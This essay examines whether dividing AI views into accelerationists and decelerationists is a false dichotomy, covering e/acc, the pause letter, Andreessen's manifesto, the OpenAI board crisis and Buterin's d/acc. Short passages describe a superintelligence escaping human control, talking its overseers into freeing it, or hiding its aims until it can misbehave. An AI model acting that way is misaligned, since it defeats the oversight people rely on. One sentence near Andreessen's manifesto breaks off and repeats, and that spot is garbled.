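# Is the split between AI accelerationists and decelerationists a false dichotomy?

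## How the two camps were named, up to October 2023

A few pseudonymous technologists started the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, on Twitter (now X) in May 2022. Its members hold that technology, and artificial intelligence above all, should advance as fast as markets allow. They call anyone who wants AI slowed a "decel", short for decelerationist, and anyone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity a "doomer". Most people with these labels got them from opponents.

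Together, the labels divide views on advanced AI into two camps, one for speeding it up and one for slowing it down. Critics have called this a false dichotomy, meaning an either-or choice between options that a person could combine, or one that leaves out other options.

That complaint can be logical, descriptive or practical. The logical complaint concerns whether the two options exclude each other and cover every position. "Faster" and "slower" exclude each other when they describe one speed at one time, but AI may not have one speed. Somebody could consistently want medical AI sooner and the largest new models later. The descriptive complaint concerns whether people's views really gather around two poles, with few in between. This could happen even where logic leaves many positions open, as it does in countries with two big parties. The practical complaint concerns whether events force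 people to choose between two options. A legislator with subtle opinions about a moratorium still has to vote yes or no. The framing could fail the logical test and pass the practical one, so it helps to keep the tests separate.

### A critic's word

Shaviro (2015), in *No Speed Limit*, traces the political sense of "accelerationism" to a 2010 book by the British critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent of the idea who needed a name for a current in French philosophy after 1968. Roger Zelazny had already used the word in a 1967 science fiction novel. The passage usually quoted is from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who suggested in 1972 that the revolutionary path might be to go further with the market's own movement instead of withdrawing from it. Shaviro summarizes the idea as "the only way out is the way through", meaning that the way to get past capitalism is to push it to its extreme. Noys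 (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, still defines the movement by its hope of a postcapitalist future.

Nick Land, a British philosopher who led a collective at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, dropped that hope. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) begins by distinguishing two kinds of feedback. A thermostat corrects drift to keep a room near one temperature, while in a runaway circuit drift produces more drift. Land considers capitalism a runaway circuit in which commerce pays for industry, industry enlarges commerce, and the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth. He writes, "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

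In Land's account, nobody can choose between speeding up and slowing down, and the time available for deciding anything shrinks as the process speeds up. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left accelerationism, which wanted rapid technological development and an end to capitalism. Land dismissed this version because he thought their distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was "wholly artificial". If Srnicek and Williams were right, a person can favour fast technological development and oppose leaving its direction to markets. "Accelerationist" then covers more than one position, which complicates any division into two camps.

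The founders of e/acc came to this material indirectly. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. He and another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, held late-night audio discussions on Twitter. A rough transcript of one from March 2023 survives, titled *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* ("pmarca" is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen). In it, Verdon recalled that the group had bonded by mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. A friend came up with "e/acc" as a jab at "EA", the abbreviation for effective altruism. Bayeslord called it a joke label that went viral.

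The founders of e/acc kept Land's idea that markets and technology form one self-driving, intelligent process, the "techno-capital machine", but they saw it as good. In the discussion, Andreessen said that on Land's view people might be the machine's slaves. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, answered that for e/acc the machine "keeps giving". Andreessen said, "It's actually good," and Masad agreed that this was the "effective" part. The founders also turned Land's prophecy into a call for engineers at large firms to quit, start companies and feed the machine. Noys classes the result as a right accelerationism that treats the dystopian corporations of science fiction as a promise.

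Supporters of acceleration have more reason to name their opponents if they see it as a programme, which people can help along or hold back, than if they see it as a prophecy. The founders never quite settled which view they held. Bayeslord said that regulating the supply of chips could do acceleration great damage, but at the end of the same discussion maintained that the process was already under way and "baked into how the universe operates".

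### From thermodynamics to deregulation

The founders set out their reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points on Verdon's newsletter. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. The founders infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and converts it to entropy. In their account, life is matter of this kind and replicates because more copies dissipate more energy. Evolution follows as a special case.

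On this account, intelligence does the same job on a shorter time scale. An animal that recognises patterns can find food within a day, whereas blind selection would take generations. Many agents together form what the founders call meta-organisms, such as firms and states, which compete for resources. In a market, resources tend to flow to the firms that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The founders therefore call capitalism "a form of intelligence", an idea they credit to Land.

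The next step carries most of the political weight, and it has some mathematics in it. The founders cite a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which they render as: the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple version is easy to derive. Let each type *i* make up a share *pᵢ* of the population and grow at a fixed rate *fᵢ*, and let *f̄* be the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average gain share, at the rate *pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)*. Adding up what this does to the average gives

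*df̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²*

and the right-hand side is the variance. Take two business models with equal shares that grow at 2% and 4% a year. The average is 3%, and selection between them raises it by 0.01 percentage points a year. If they grow at 0% and 6%, the average is still 3%, but it now rises nine times as fast. A more varied population adapts sooner.

The founders therefore oppose control from above. They argue that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system and on information that degrades as it moves up the hierarchy, and that a corrupt official at the top can damage everything below. They add that regulators suppress variance to make the system easier to steer, which slows adaptation. They think it is better to let uses for a new technology emerge through the free market. The notes contrast this view with the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism (AGI, artificial general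 intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work).

The claim in this argument that diverse populations adapt faster is well founded. It is a much bigger claim that physics favours large civilisations, and the founders offer no calculation that extends England's proposal from driven matter to firms and states.

Two objections are more fundamental. One, which a reader raised in a comment under the notes, is that what the universe favours need not be good. Suppose a doctor declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be correct about nitrogen, but that is no reason to let her die. *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, a podcast interview (Adams and Hoffman, 2024), has a chapter on the same question, headed "Cancer Also Grows?"

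The founders offer some replies in the notes. They expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious "zombie" intelligences, so that selection would not leave the universe empty of experience. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of things, and they warn that a civilisation which tries to stand still will fail. The first reply is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the conscious minds that win out might treat people badly. The comparison with geocentrism depends on valuing more intelligence in whatever body, and that value does not come from the physics. The warning about standing still is the most persuasive, but it counts only against permanent stasis, and most people who worry about AI have asked for much less than that. The founders also say outright that e/acc is about "having faith" in the process of adaptation.

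The other objection is that variance helps only when the population can survive failures. Fisher's variance is the spread among many types that exist side by side. The average improves as worse types become rarer and better ones more common. A gamble that the whole population takes at once also has high variance, because the outcome could be very good or very bad, but a loss leaves no better types for selection to favor. Verdon moved between the two senses in the March 2023 discussion when he invoked Fisher, then granted that more variance meant "more potential for downside" as well as for upside.

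Bayeslord's reply was more specific to AI. He argued that keeping powerful models in a few hands creates a steep gap between those few and everybody else, which makes it very profitable to build such a model for nefarious purposes. If models are released widely, he said, the whole of society upgrades its defences in step. Verdon compared this to the pandemic, when American states tried different policies and learned from one another while China committed to a single approach. Both arguments seem reasonable for harms that are small and leave time to adjust, such as fraud or attacks on software. They do not apply to what worries people most about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work), which is that the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover. The states could compare results because no single state's policy could end the experiment for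 all of them.

Bayeslord knew this case. He said he had been unsettled by a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the idea that some inventions might devastate civilisation by default. The remedy unsettled him most. In his loose paraphrase, Bostrom recommended world government, predictive policing and a global panopticon. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," he said. The founders considered control at least as real a danger as AI.

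### Why the founders wanted a sharp line

In March 2023, Verdon said, "Deceleration and vying for control are strongly correlated and they are the same goal." He reasoned that people who want to run a system need it to be predictable, and that they lose control of one that changes quickly. But saying the goals are the same is a much stronger claim than saying they are correlated. A parent, an artist or a worried engineer may want AI to move more slowly without wanting to run anything. If the goals were identical, a moderate position would be impossible, since anyone who asked for a little less speed would also be asking for a little more control.

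The participants also thought that rules tend to spread and get stricter. Andreessen pointed to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A global company tends to adopt the strictest rule it faces anywhere, and California had already copied the European one. In his view the law had strengthened the large incumbents. Verdon feared that opponents would search the AI supply chain for a sensitive point, most likely the chips, and then let only approved organisations buy them. Bayeslord mentioned proposals to license the training of models, and joked about a regulator for matrix multiplication that would put your algorithm through phase 3 trials. Anyone who expects this will see a modest rule as a step towards the next one. The GDPR is decent evidence that rules spread between places, but it does not show that they tighten over time, and scientists have sometimes relaxed restrictions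 that they had imposed on themselves.

Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, a podcast from the same month in which Verdon and Bayeslord debated the AI commentator Nathan Labenz, has a chapter titled "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside". Nobody can identify the people who miss out on the cures and growth that caution prevents, so a debate that dwells on risks will undercount these losses. Verdon also complained that gifted friends had read so much about AI doom that they became depressed about the future. The economic point is fair, but it calls for weighing harms against benefits, and someone who does so may well take a position between the two camps.

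The founders rejected an assumption that moderates take for granted, which is that somebody should be in control. Moderates argue only about how much control to exert. Bayeslord thought it hubris to believe that anyone could write rules for so complex a system and get it to go where they wanted. Verdon saw the dispute as "a war of top down vs bottoms up", and on that view a compromise on speed concedes that someone at the top should set it.

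In practice, they were softer than this. Asparouhova (2024) reports in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, that Verdon and Bayeslord repeatedly said they supported alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Bayeslord forbade his followers to claim otherwise and called such reliability engineering "valuable work". Yet Verdon also announced that "acceleration is the only option". Verdon later debated the safety advocate Connor Leahy, and a reviewer in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* distinguished a bold Jezos from a civil one and wished that he would fully own or disown each position. Verdon said that e/acc people and effective altruists went to the same parties and had interesting conversations. Some critics later argued that the two camps share one ideology.

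### What the pause letter asked for

The supposed other camp got a text a few weeks after those conversations, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

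The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The institute said it was not calling for "a pause on AI development in general". It wanted research to turn to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and developers to help policymakers "dramatically accelerate" work on AI governance, including new regulators and public money for safety research.

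Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". A limit on the computing power used in a single training run could mark the boundary, and existing products could stay on the market. The staff also argued that a pause can lead to faster progress, citing the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed at the conference on rules for doing them safely, and then made rapid advances for decades. The example shows that a moratorium can end, but whether it sped up progress is harder to say, since nobody knows how biotechnology would have fared without it.

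The label "decelerationist" fits the letter's position on the largest training runs, but it is wrong for everything else in AI. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months and for protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody then knew how to meet. The institute's staff also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer" than the pause. An accelerationist who expected the restrictions to be extended rather than lifted could therefore find some support for that view. But the institute wanted to stop only one activity for a time, while continuing many others and speeding up a few, a coherent position that the two-camp framing leaves out.

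The signatures also fit the framing badly. Emad Mostaque signed while running Stability AI, a company that builds generative models. Elon Musk signed too, although Verdon had held him up that same month as an ideal accelerationist who "wants to accelerate to the stars". The institute acknowledged that not all its signatories agreed with the whole letter, so a signature is weak evidence of anyone's general outlook. Still, Musk's signature is awkward for the theory that people who want rockets and people who want a pause have opposite temperaments.

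### Andreessen's list of enemies

In March 2023 Andreessen had not been sure that he counted as a full effective accelerationist, and had asked the founders to judge. By the autumn he carried "e/acc" in his Twitter name. On 16 October he published Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*|

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", his own statement of accelerationist beliefs, at about 5,000 words. Verdon's and Bayeslord's Twitter names head its list of "patron saints", which also includes Land. Andreessen takes the idea of the techno-capital machine from Land, but where Land has it ruling humans, Andreessen writes that "It serves us" and calls it perhaps the most pro-human thing there is. He also differs here from the founders, who profess no particular allegiance to biological life in their notes.

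Andreessen writes that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. They include stagnation, central planning and the precautionary principle, as well as monopolies and regulatory capture, which many of his critics dislike as much as he does. He separately lists names under which he believes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" has been carried out. These include "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "de-growth". The list therefore groups engineers who test models for faults before release with activists who want the economy to shrink.

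On AI he goes further than the founders did in their notes. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, and he calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI that people stopped from existing could have prevented them. His examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. The argument depends heavily on the word "any", which treats all delays alike. Delaying a system that detects tumours may well lead to deaths, but delaying one that helps someone make a weapon may prevent them. He repeats the opportunity-cost argument and leaves out the harm that going ahead could do.

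Reporters noticed at once that the two camps left out the people in between. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* described Andreessen as "fighting a strawman" in a battle between good accelerationists and evil decels. Its reporter said he loved hammers, indoor plumbing and his Nintendo Switch, and thought the real argument was about who gets a say in how a technology is used. Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, told him that even the Luddites had objected to particular uses of machines, not to technology itself.

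Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, gave Andreessen more credit. He accepted that some people, such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, hold a wholly negative view of generative AI. But he doubted that anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and he asked about the lives that AI might end. His main criticism was that Andreessen "lays waste to everything between" his own extreme and the opposite one. Meyer argued that risk management and tech ethics need not prevent abundance and could help a society choose how to reach it. He wanted abundance too, and hoped someone would soon write a positive manifesto with a less fundamentalist way to achieve it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published one the following month.

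## The OpenAI crisis and Buterin's alternative, November 2023 to 2025

On 17 November 2023, ten days before Buterin's essay appeared, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The dispute seemed to be between accelerationists and decelerationists. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who removed him had lost their seats.

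Many people saw this as a fight between accelerationists and decelerationists. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, wrote that Team Capitalism had won and Team Leviathan, those who regard AI as a dangerous creature that needs restraint, had lost. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Some facts supported this view. Helen Toner, a director, had worked in effective altruist philanthropy and had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of its rival Anthropic. The board then hired an interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had said in September that he wanted AI development to slow from a speed of ten to a one or a two.

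The board gave a different reason, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Shear, the supposed decel, said when he took the job that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have accepted the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models.

Later accounts mostly agree with this. In May 2024 Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development as causes. Two directors who joined after the crisis oversaw the review, and OpenAI published only a summary,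 so it deserves less weight than a full public report would. But Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, also stressed honesty in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another.

Sutskever's testimony also contains the best evidence for the two-camp reading. He said that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and that Toner thought the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Few people who put speed first would say that. Still, the crisis looks mainly like a dispute about trust. Safety was involved because directors cannot judge whether a company is being careful if they cannot rely on what its chief executive tells them. The employees had shares to sell in a pending deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion,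 which was reason enough to want Altman back, whatever they thought about the speed of AI.

### Buterin's argument

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin starts close to Andreessen's position. He thinks delaying technology does great harm, and he points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, where the world wars appear as dips in a line that keeps rising thanks to better food, sanitation and medicine. He considers American drug regulators far too cautious, and he worries about slowing even a single sector, because sectors depend on one another.

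Unlike Andreessen, Buterin thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that companies maximising profit will not find the right direction automatically. He points to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and to solar panels, which improved because concern about the climate moved engineers to work on them and governments to pay for research. He says one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, but somebody has to decide to build the fix. He explicitly rejects the idea that an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'" deserves the credit. Competition between manufacturers did do much to make solar panels cheap, as the e/acc founders could answer, but public money created much of the early demand.

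Buterin makes AI an exception to his optimism about technology. He compares its rise to humans overtaking monkeys, since AI is a new kind of mind that may surpass ours. He thinks this comparison is better than the ones made by people who call AI just another technology, like the printing press or the aeroplane, whose critics turned out on balance to be wrong. A hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave some people to rebuild. To explain why a superintelligence might be hostile, he gives the standard argument from "instrumental convergence". Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so humans could be in the way of systems with very different goals. He grants that this argument is speculative but notes that it has survived over a decade of scrutiny.

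Buterin would worry about superintelligence even if everybody survived, because he doubts that the humans giving it orders would stay in charge for long. He compares them to an eight-year-old child who legally owns you as a slave. Given enough time to talk, you could probably get the child to sign a paper setting you free.

The usual remedy among people with these fears is to put advanced AI under a single international project. Buterin fears such a project too, because rulers have never been able to pay attention to everybody, and AI could remove this limit. He reasons that if OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500, or a board of five, might keep a country under control. OpenAI's directors had just acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves, and he called the result an "abject failure" of a well-meant structure. His complaint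 was that so few people had made the decision, while others focused on whether the wrong camp had won or lost.

He also doubts the opposite remedy, in which many competing AIs keep one another in check. The leading program on Ethereum's network fell from over 70% of it to under 45%, but only through a deliberate, coordinated effort by developers to keep any single program from dominating. A superintelligence that improved itself might pull ahead too fast for any such correction. Buterin prefers to build AI as tools that people direct step by step, then connect people to those tools more closely through brain-computer interfaces, and eventually merge humans and machines. Some sympathetic readers objected to the merger, saying that anyone who wants to preserve human values should start from human lives as they are now and first do no harm.

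The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen recognised that all this fits poorly on a single scale. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that Buterin's essay was not solely a call to stop, slow down or go faster, and that it combined ideas people often think are in tension.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin calls his programme d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and he asks readers to think of defence first. Where people can protect themselves easily, they have less need of a powerful protector. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made invasion hard and helped a decentralised democracy to last. Similarly, faster vaccines reduce the case for compulsion in a pandemic, and a more secure internet reduces the case for surveillance.

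He sorts defensive technologies into four domains:

- Physical defence protects people and infrastructure on a large scale. The satellite network Starlink, for instance, kept Ukraine connected during the war.
- Biological defence protects against disease. Cleaner indoor air slows the spread of airborne viruses, including ones that nobody has identified yet.
- Cyber defence covers digital attacks where people readily agree on who the attacker is. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving one fact while revealing nothing else, you could show that you are a citizen of a country without showing which citizen.
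- Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who is attacking, such as disputes over misinformation. Community Notes on Twitter displays the corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve, instead of the most popular ones.

The underlying idea is older, as Buterin says. Effective altruists had long written about differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Researchers at Oxford had set out the principle at length in 2022.

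A made-up example shows why the word "relative" matters. Suppose engineered viruses will become easy to make in ten years, and vaccines that take only a month to produce will arrive in twelve, leaving people exposed for two years. If all technology moves twice as fast, the dates become five and six years from now, and the exposure lasts one year. At half speed, the dates become 20 and 24 years from now, and the exposure lasts four. Accelerationists have a point, since speeding everything up shortens the dangerous period, although it also makes it start sooner. No uniform change in speed eliminates that period, but bringing only the vaccines forward by three years would, because they would then arrive a year before the viruses become easy to make.

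Buterin tells effective accelerationists that d/acc is a "subspecies of e/acc", only more selective and intentional. This is partly salesmanship, as he tells techno-libertarians and solarpunks (who imagine a green high-tech future) the same thing about their creeds. He is also courting engineers. The AI safety movement mostly told them to stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes, and he wanted to offer them something worth building. Taken literally, the subspecies claim is only half right. Buterin shares the enthusiasm of e/acc's founders for technology, but they doubted that anybody could or should choose its direction, and his proposal is to choose one. He would also accept government intervention where cultural pressure fails.

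### Monopoly or delay

That month Buterin had run nine informal polls, three on each of three online platforms. He asked whether people would rather see highly advanced AI monopolised by one group with a decade's head start, or delayed by a decade for everyone. The group was a corporation in one version, a government in another and a multinational body in the third. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

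Chance probably doesn't explain the result. If opinion had been evenly split and the polls independent, delay would have won all nine about once in 512 attempts. But the respondents chose to answer, most of them presumably followed Buterin, and people drawn to cryptocurrency tend to distrust central authority. Repeating the poll with similar audiences doesn't remove that bias. Buterin also offered only two options, which left out anyone who wanted AI released widely and at once, as e/acc supporters do.

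The polls reveal little about the public, but they suggest that many people in a pro-technology crowd would accept ten years without advanced AI if the alternative was a monopoly. That fits poorly with the two-camp framing, in which enthusiasts should be the last to choose delay. Buterin wondered whether a ban on the most advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, could be more popular than licensing if governments also made the permitted models open source. The ban would be stricter than the pause letter's proposal, while the open-source requirement would be more permissive than what most regulators favour. He later discussed d/acc on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. One topic was why trust in authority is an overlooked cause of disagreements about AI. Two people with the same estimate of the danger could well disagree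 about a pause because only one of them trusts whoever would enforce it.

### Objections to d/acc

Some readers thought that AI might favour attackers whatever people try to build. Developers can train an AI to manipulate people because success is easy to measure. Training one to protect people from manipulation is much harder to score, since it must tell good persuasion from bad. AI may also favour centralisation, because copies of a single system can run a huge organisation without the usual difficulty of getting people to cooperate. Buterin can answer that people should build defences deliberately because defence may not win by default. This answer is fairly convincing for disease, since an air filter works however clever the attacker was, but less convincing for persuasion.

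Another objection is that people had time to solve the environmental problems he cites. Londoners breathed filthy air for generations before the city cleaned it up, and diplomats were able to negotiate over the ozone layer. People might get only one chance to keep a superintelligence under control. Buterin partly accepts this, since he treats AI as an exception, but his best historical evidence then does not cover the case that worries him most.

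One reply is that capability may rise with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of capability. An escaped system that was somewhat more capable than the systems under human control could then still lose, because people would hold most of the computers and weapons. Nobody knows whether returns diminish like this for an AI that redesigns itself. The reply also depends on people noticing the escape in time.

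Buterin concedes that some technologies will serve both attack and defence. He compares "defence" with "freedom", an idea that people find useful although they disagree about borderline cases. The comparison is fair for most of his list, which includes things like air filters that have little use in an attack. But a general-purpose AI model can help one person repair a flaw in a program and another exploit it, so technology that serves both purposes is central to the debate about AI, not a borderline case.

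### Slowing the bad as well

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who argued that speeding up good technologies was not enough and that someone also had to slow the bad ones. As Buterin (2025) restated their case in *d/acc*, published on 5 January of that year, people could build all the defences he proposed if they had half a century, but AGI looked about three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. Buterin admitted that he had offered only vague appeals against risky forms of superintelligence, and he set out what regulation he would support if the risk was high and the time short.

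Buterin still rejected a general slowdown. He thought that delay would do harm and that a slowdown would be unstable, because outside a totalitarian world whoever cheats gets ahead. He allowed that restraint can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons. He was also wary of rules that fit only today's technology. A Californian bill, SB 1047, had singled out models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of a catastrophe.

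Buterin's first tool was legal liability, which does not depend on a particular way of building AI. He would start by holding users liable, because they decide what an AI does. Since many users could never pay for a disaster, he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and does catastrophic harm with it. This would give a laboratory or power company a reason to secure its systems in advance, which is the kind of defensive work d/acc favors. But liability would not deter people who don't expect to be around to face a lawsuit, and Buterin concedes that it does not reach armies.

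If Buterin were convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, which would stop working unless it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would be valid for every device or for none, so that no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover laptops and other consumer devices. The bodies would keep signing until there were warning signs of catastrophic damage from AI, and people would use the pause to prepare at wartime speed. Buterin calls both tools stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and the defences would have to be ready by then.

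By the e/acc founders' standard, Buterin's plan to put a switch on AI chips made him a decel, since Verdon had warned in March 2023 that opponents of AI would go after the chips. In one way the plan went further than the Future of Life Institute's letter, which left existing products running, because the switch would also turn off most of the AI that people already used. But the institute wanted its pause at once, while Buterin wanted builders to carry on unless the danger became visible and to be able to stop if it did, a consistent view that neither label describes.

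An all-or-nothing switch fits poorly with the rest of d/acc. Differential development was attractive because nobody had to set one speed for everything, yet the switch would stop a cluster designing vaccines along with one designing weapons. And since the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by withholding its own. Buterin could reply that the power to stop everyone is less dangerous than the power to run AI alone, because a body that stops everyone gains no lead over anybody, and that seems right. But a few officials would still have to decide when the critical moment had come, and he had set out to avoid leaving such decisions to a few people.

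### Buterin and Verdon in 2026

The two men argued about this in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast debate released on 25 March by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's venture capital firm. The hosts' central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration. According to a second-hand account, *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon holds that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or technical constraints can concentrate it. On this view, people who slow down to build safeguards may let less scrupulous rivals pull ahead.

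The same article raises a difficulty for both Buterin and Verdon. Developers of the most advanced models depend on chips from a handful of manufacturers and on data centres that a few companies own. Buterin's cryptographic tools do not change who owns the hardware, and Verdon's argument relies on competition to spread power, but few can afford to compete.

According to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, Buterin said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four, and that a delay of four years was worthwhile but one of 400 years was unacceptable. Someone who reasons like this is weighing the benefits and harms of each further year of delay, and could favor a longer or shorter one as the facts change. Verdon's doubt about steering remained, and Buterin partly shared it, questioning whether humanity was really able to choose the eight-year path.

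## Critics of the framing and the case for conditional views, 2023 to 2026

Buterin was one of many technology enthusiasts who made an exception for the most powerful AI. The exception was common among the rationalists, an online community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason and decide. Accelerationists call Yudkowsky a "decel" because he wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI. In late 2023, rationalist writers complained that e/acc supporters were applying "decel" to people who supported nuclear power and most other technology more strongly than almost anyone.

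### Everything except AGI

Yudkowsky's statements support the complaint. When someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough had to survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The philosopher Émile Torres quotes this with justified alarm in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). But the reply also shows that Yudkowsky wants humanity to settle space, which suggests that he doesn't oppose technology in general.

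In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for a ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest genetically engineering a team of supergeniuses to help the planet through the transition.

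People who make an exception of AGI mostly share Buterin's view that AI is a new kind of mind, which makes technology's good record a poor guide to it. Some instead cite what happened when beings with more intelligence or better technology met beings with less. Humans took over other animals' habitats and put some of the animals in factory farms, and colonisers enslaved people who were just as intelligent but had weaker weapons. They also argue that benefits cannot offset a large enough harm. For example, a country with abundant nuclear energy would lose it in a full-scale nuclear war.

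Accelerationists answer that critics have called many technologies exceptional. They say such a large exception needs specific evidence, and that they hear only general reasoning about minds nobody has built. They add that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. In their view, language models have improved in the same way, and a pause would interrupt that process.

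This is a good argument about faults that show up in ordinary use, but it is weaker for a system that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, points to research, some of it by Anthropic, suggesting that AI systems are beginning to recognise their situation, which they would have to do to hide their aims. That shows how a system could deceive its developers, though not that any system will.

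Making an exception for AGI may also mean giving up more than it seems to. People who want everything except AGI often cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, as AI that helps medicine without endangering anybody. Some accelerationists doubt that such tools would be enough. They say that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because scanners also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. If a cure for ageing needs equally broad progress, it probably needs general-purpose AI that can do most kinds of work, which is the kind people fear. This is a serious objection to the view that little would be lost by giving up AGI, but it does not settle whether the benefits are worth the danger.

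### How one estimate can decide the camp

The case for delaying AI depends largely on how much safer the delay would make it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If, for illustration, a safe superintelligence would end all those deaths on arrival, a one-year delay would lose 60 million lives. Counting only people now alive, it would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

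Anna and Ben both value every life equally. Anna thinks another year of safety work would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 8 million lives in expectation, which she considers too few to justify the delay, so she opposes it. Ben thinks the year would cut the chance by 2 points, saving 160 million lives in expectation, so he supports it. Twitter would call her an accelerationist and him a decel, but each would switch sides if they accepted the other's estimate.

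The assumption that AI would end all deaths at once favours Anna. If AI prevented only half of them, the delay would break even at a cut of about 0.4 points. Most people who die in any year are old, so an AI that cured diseases without reversing ageing would give many of them only a few more years, which lowers the break-even point further.

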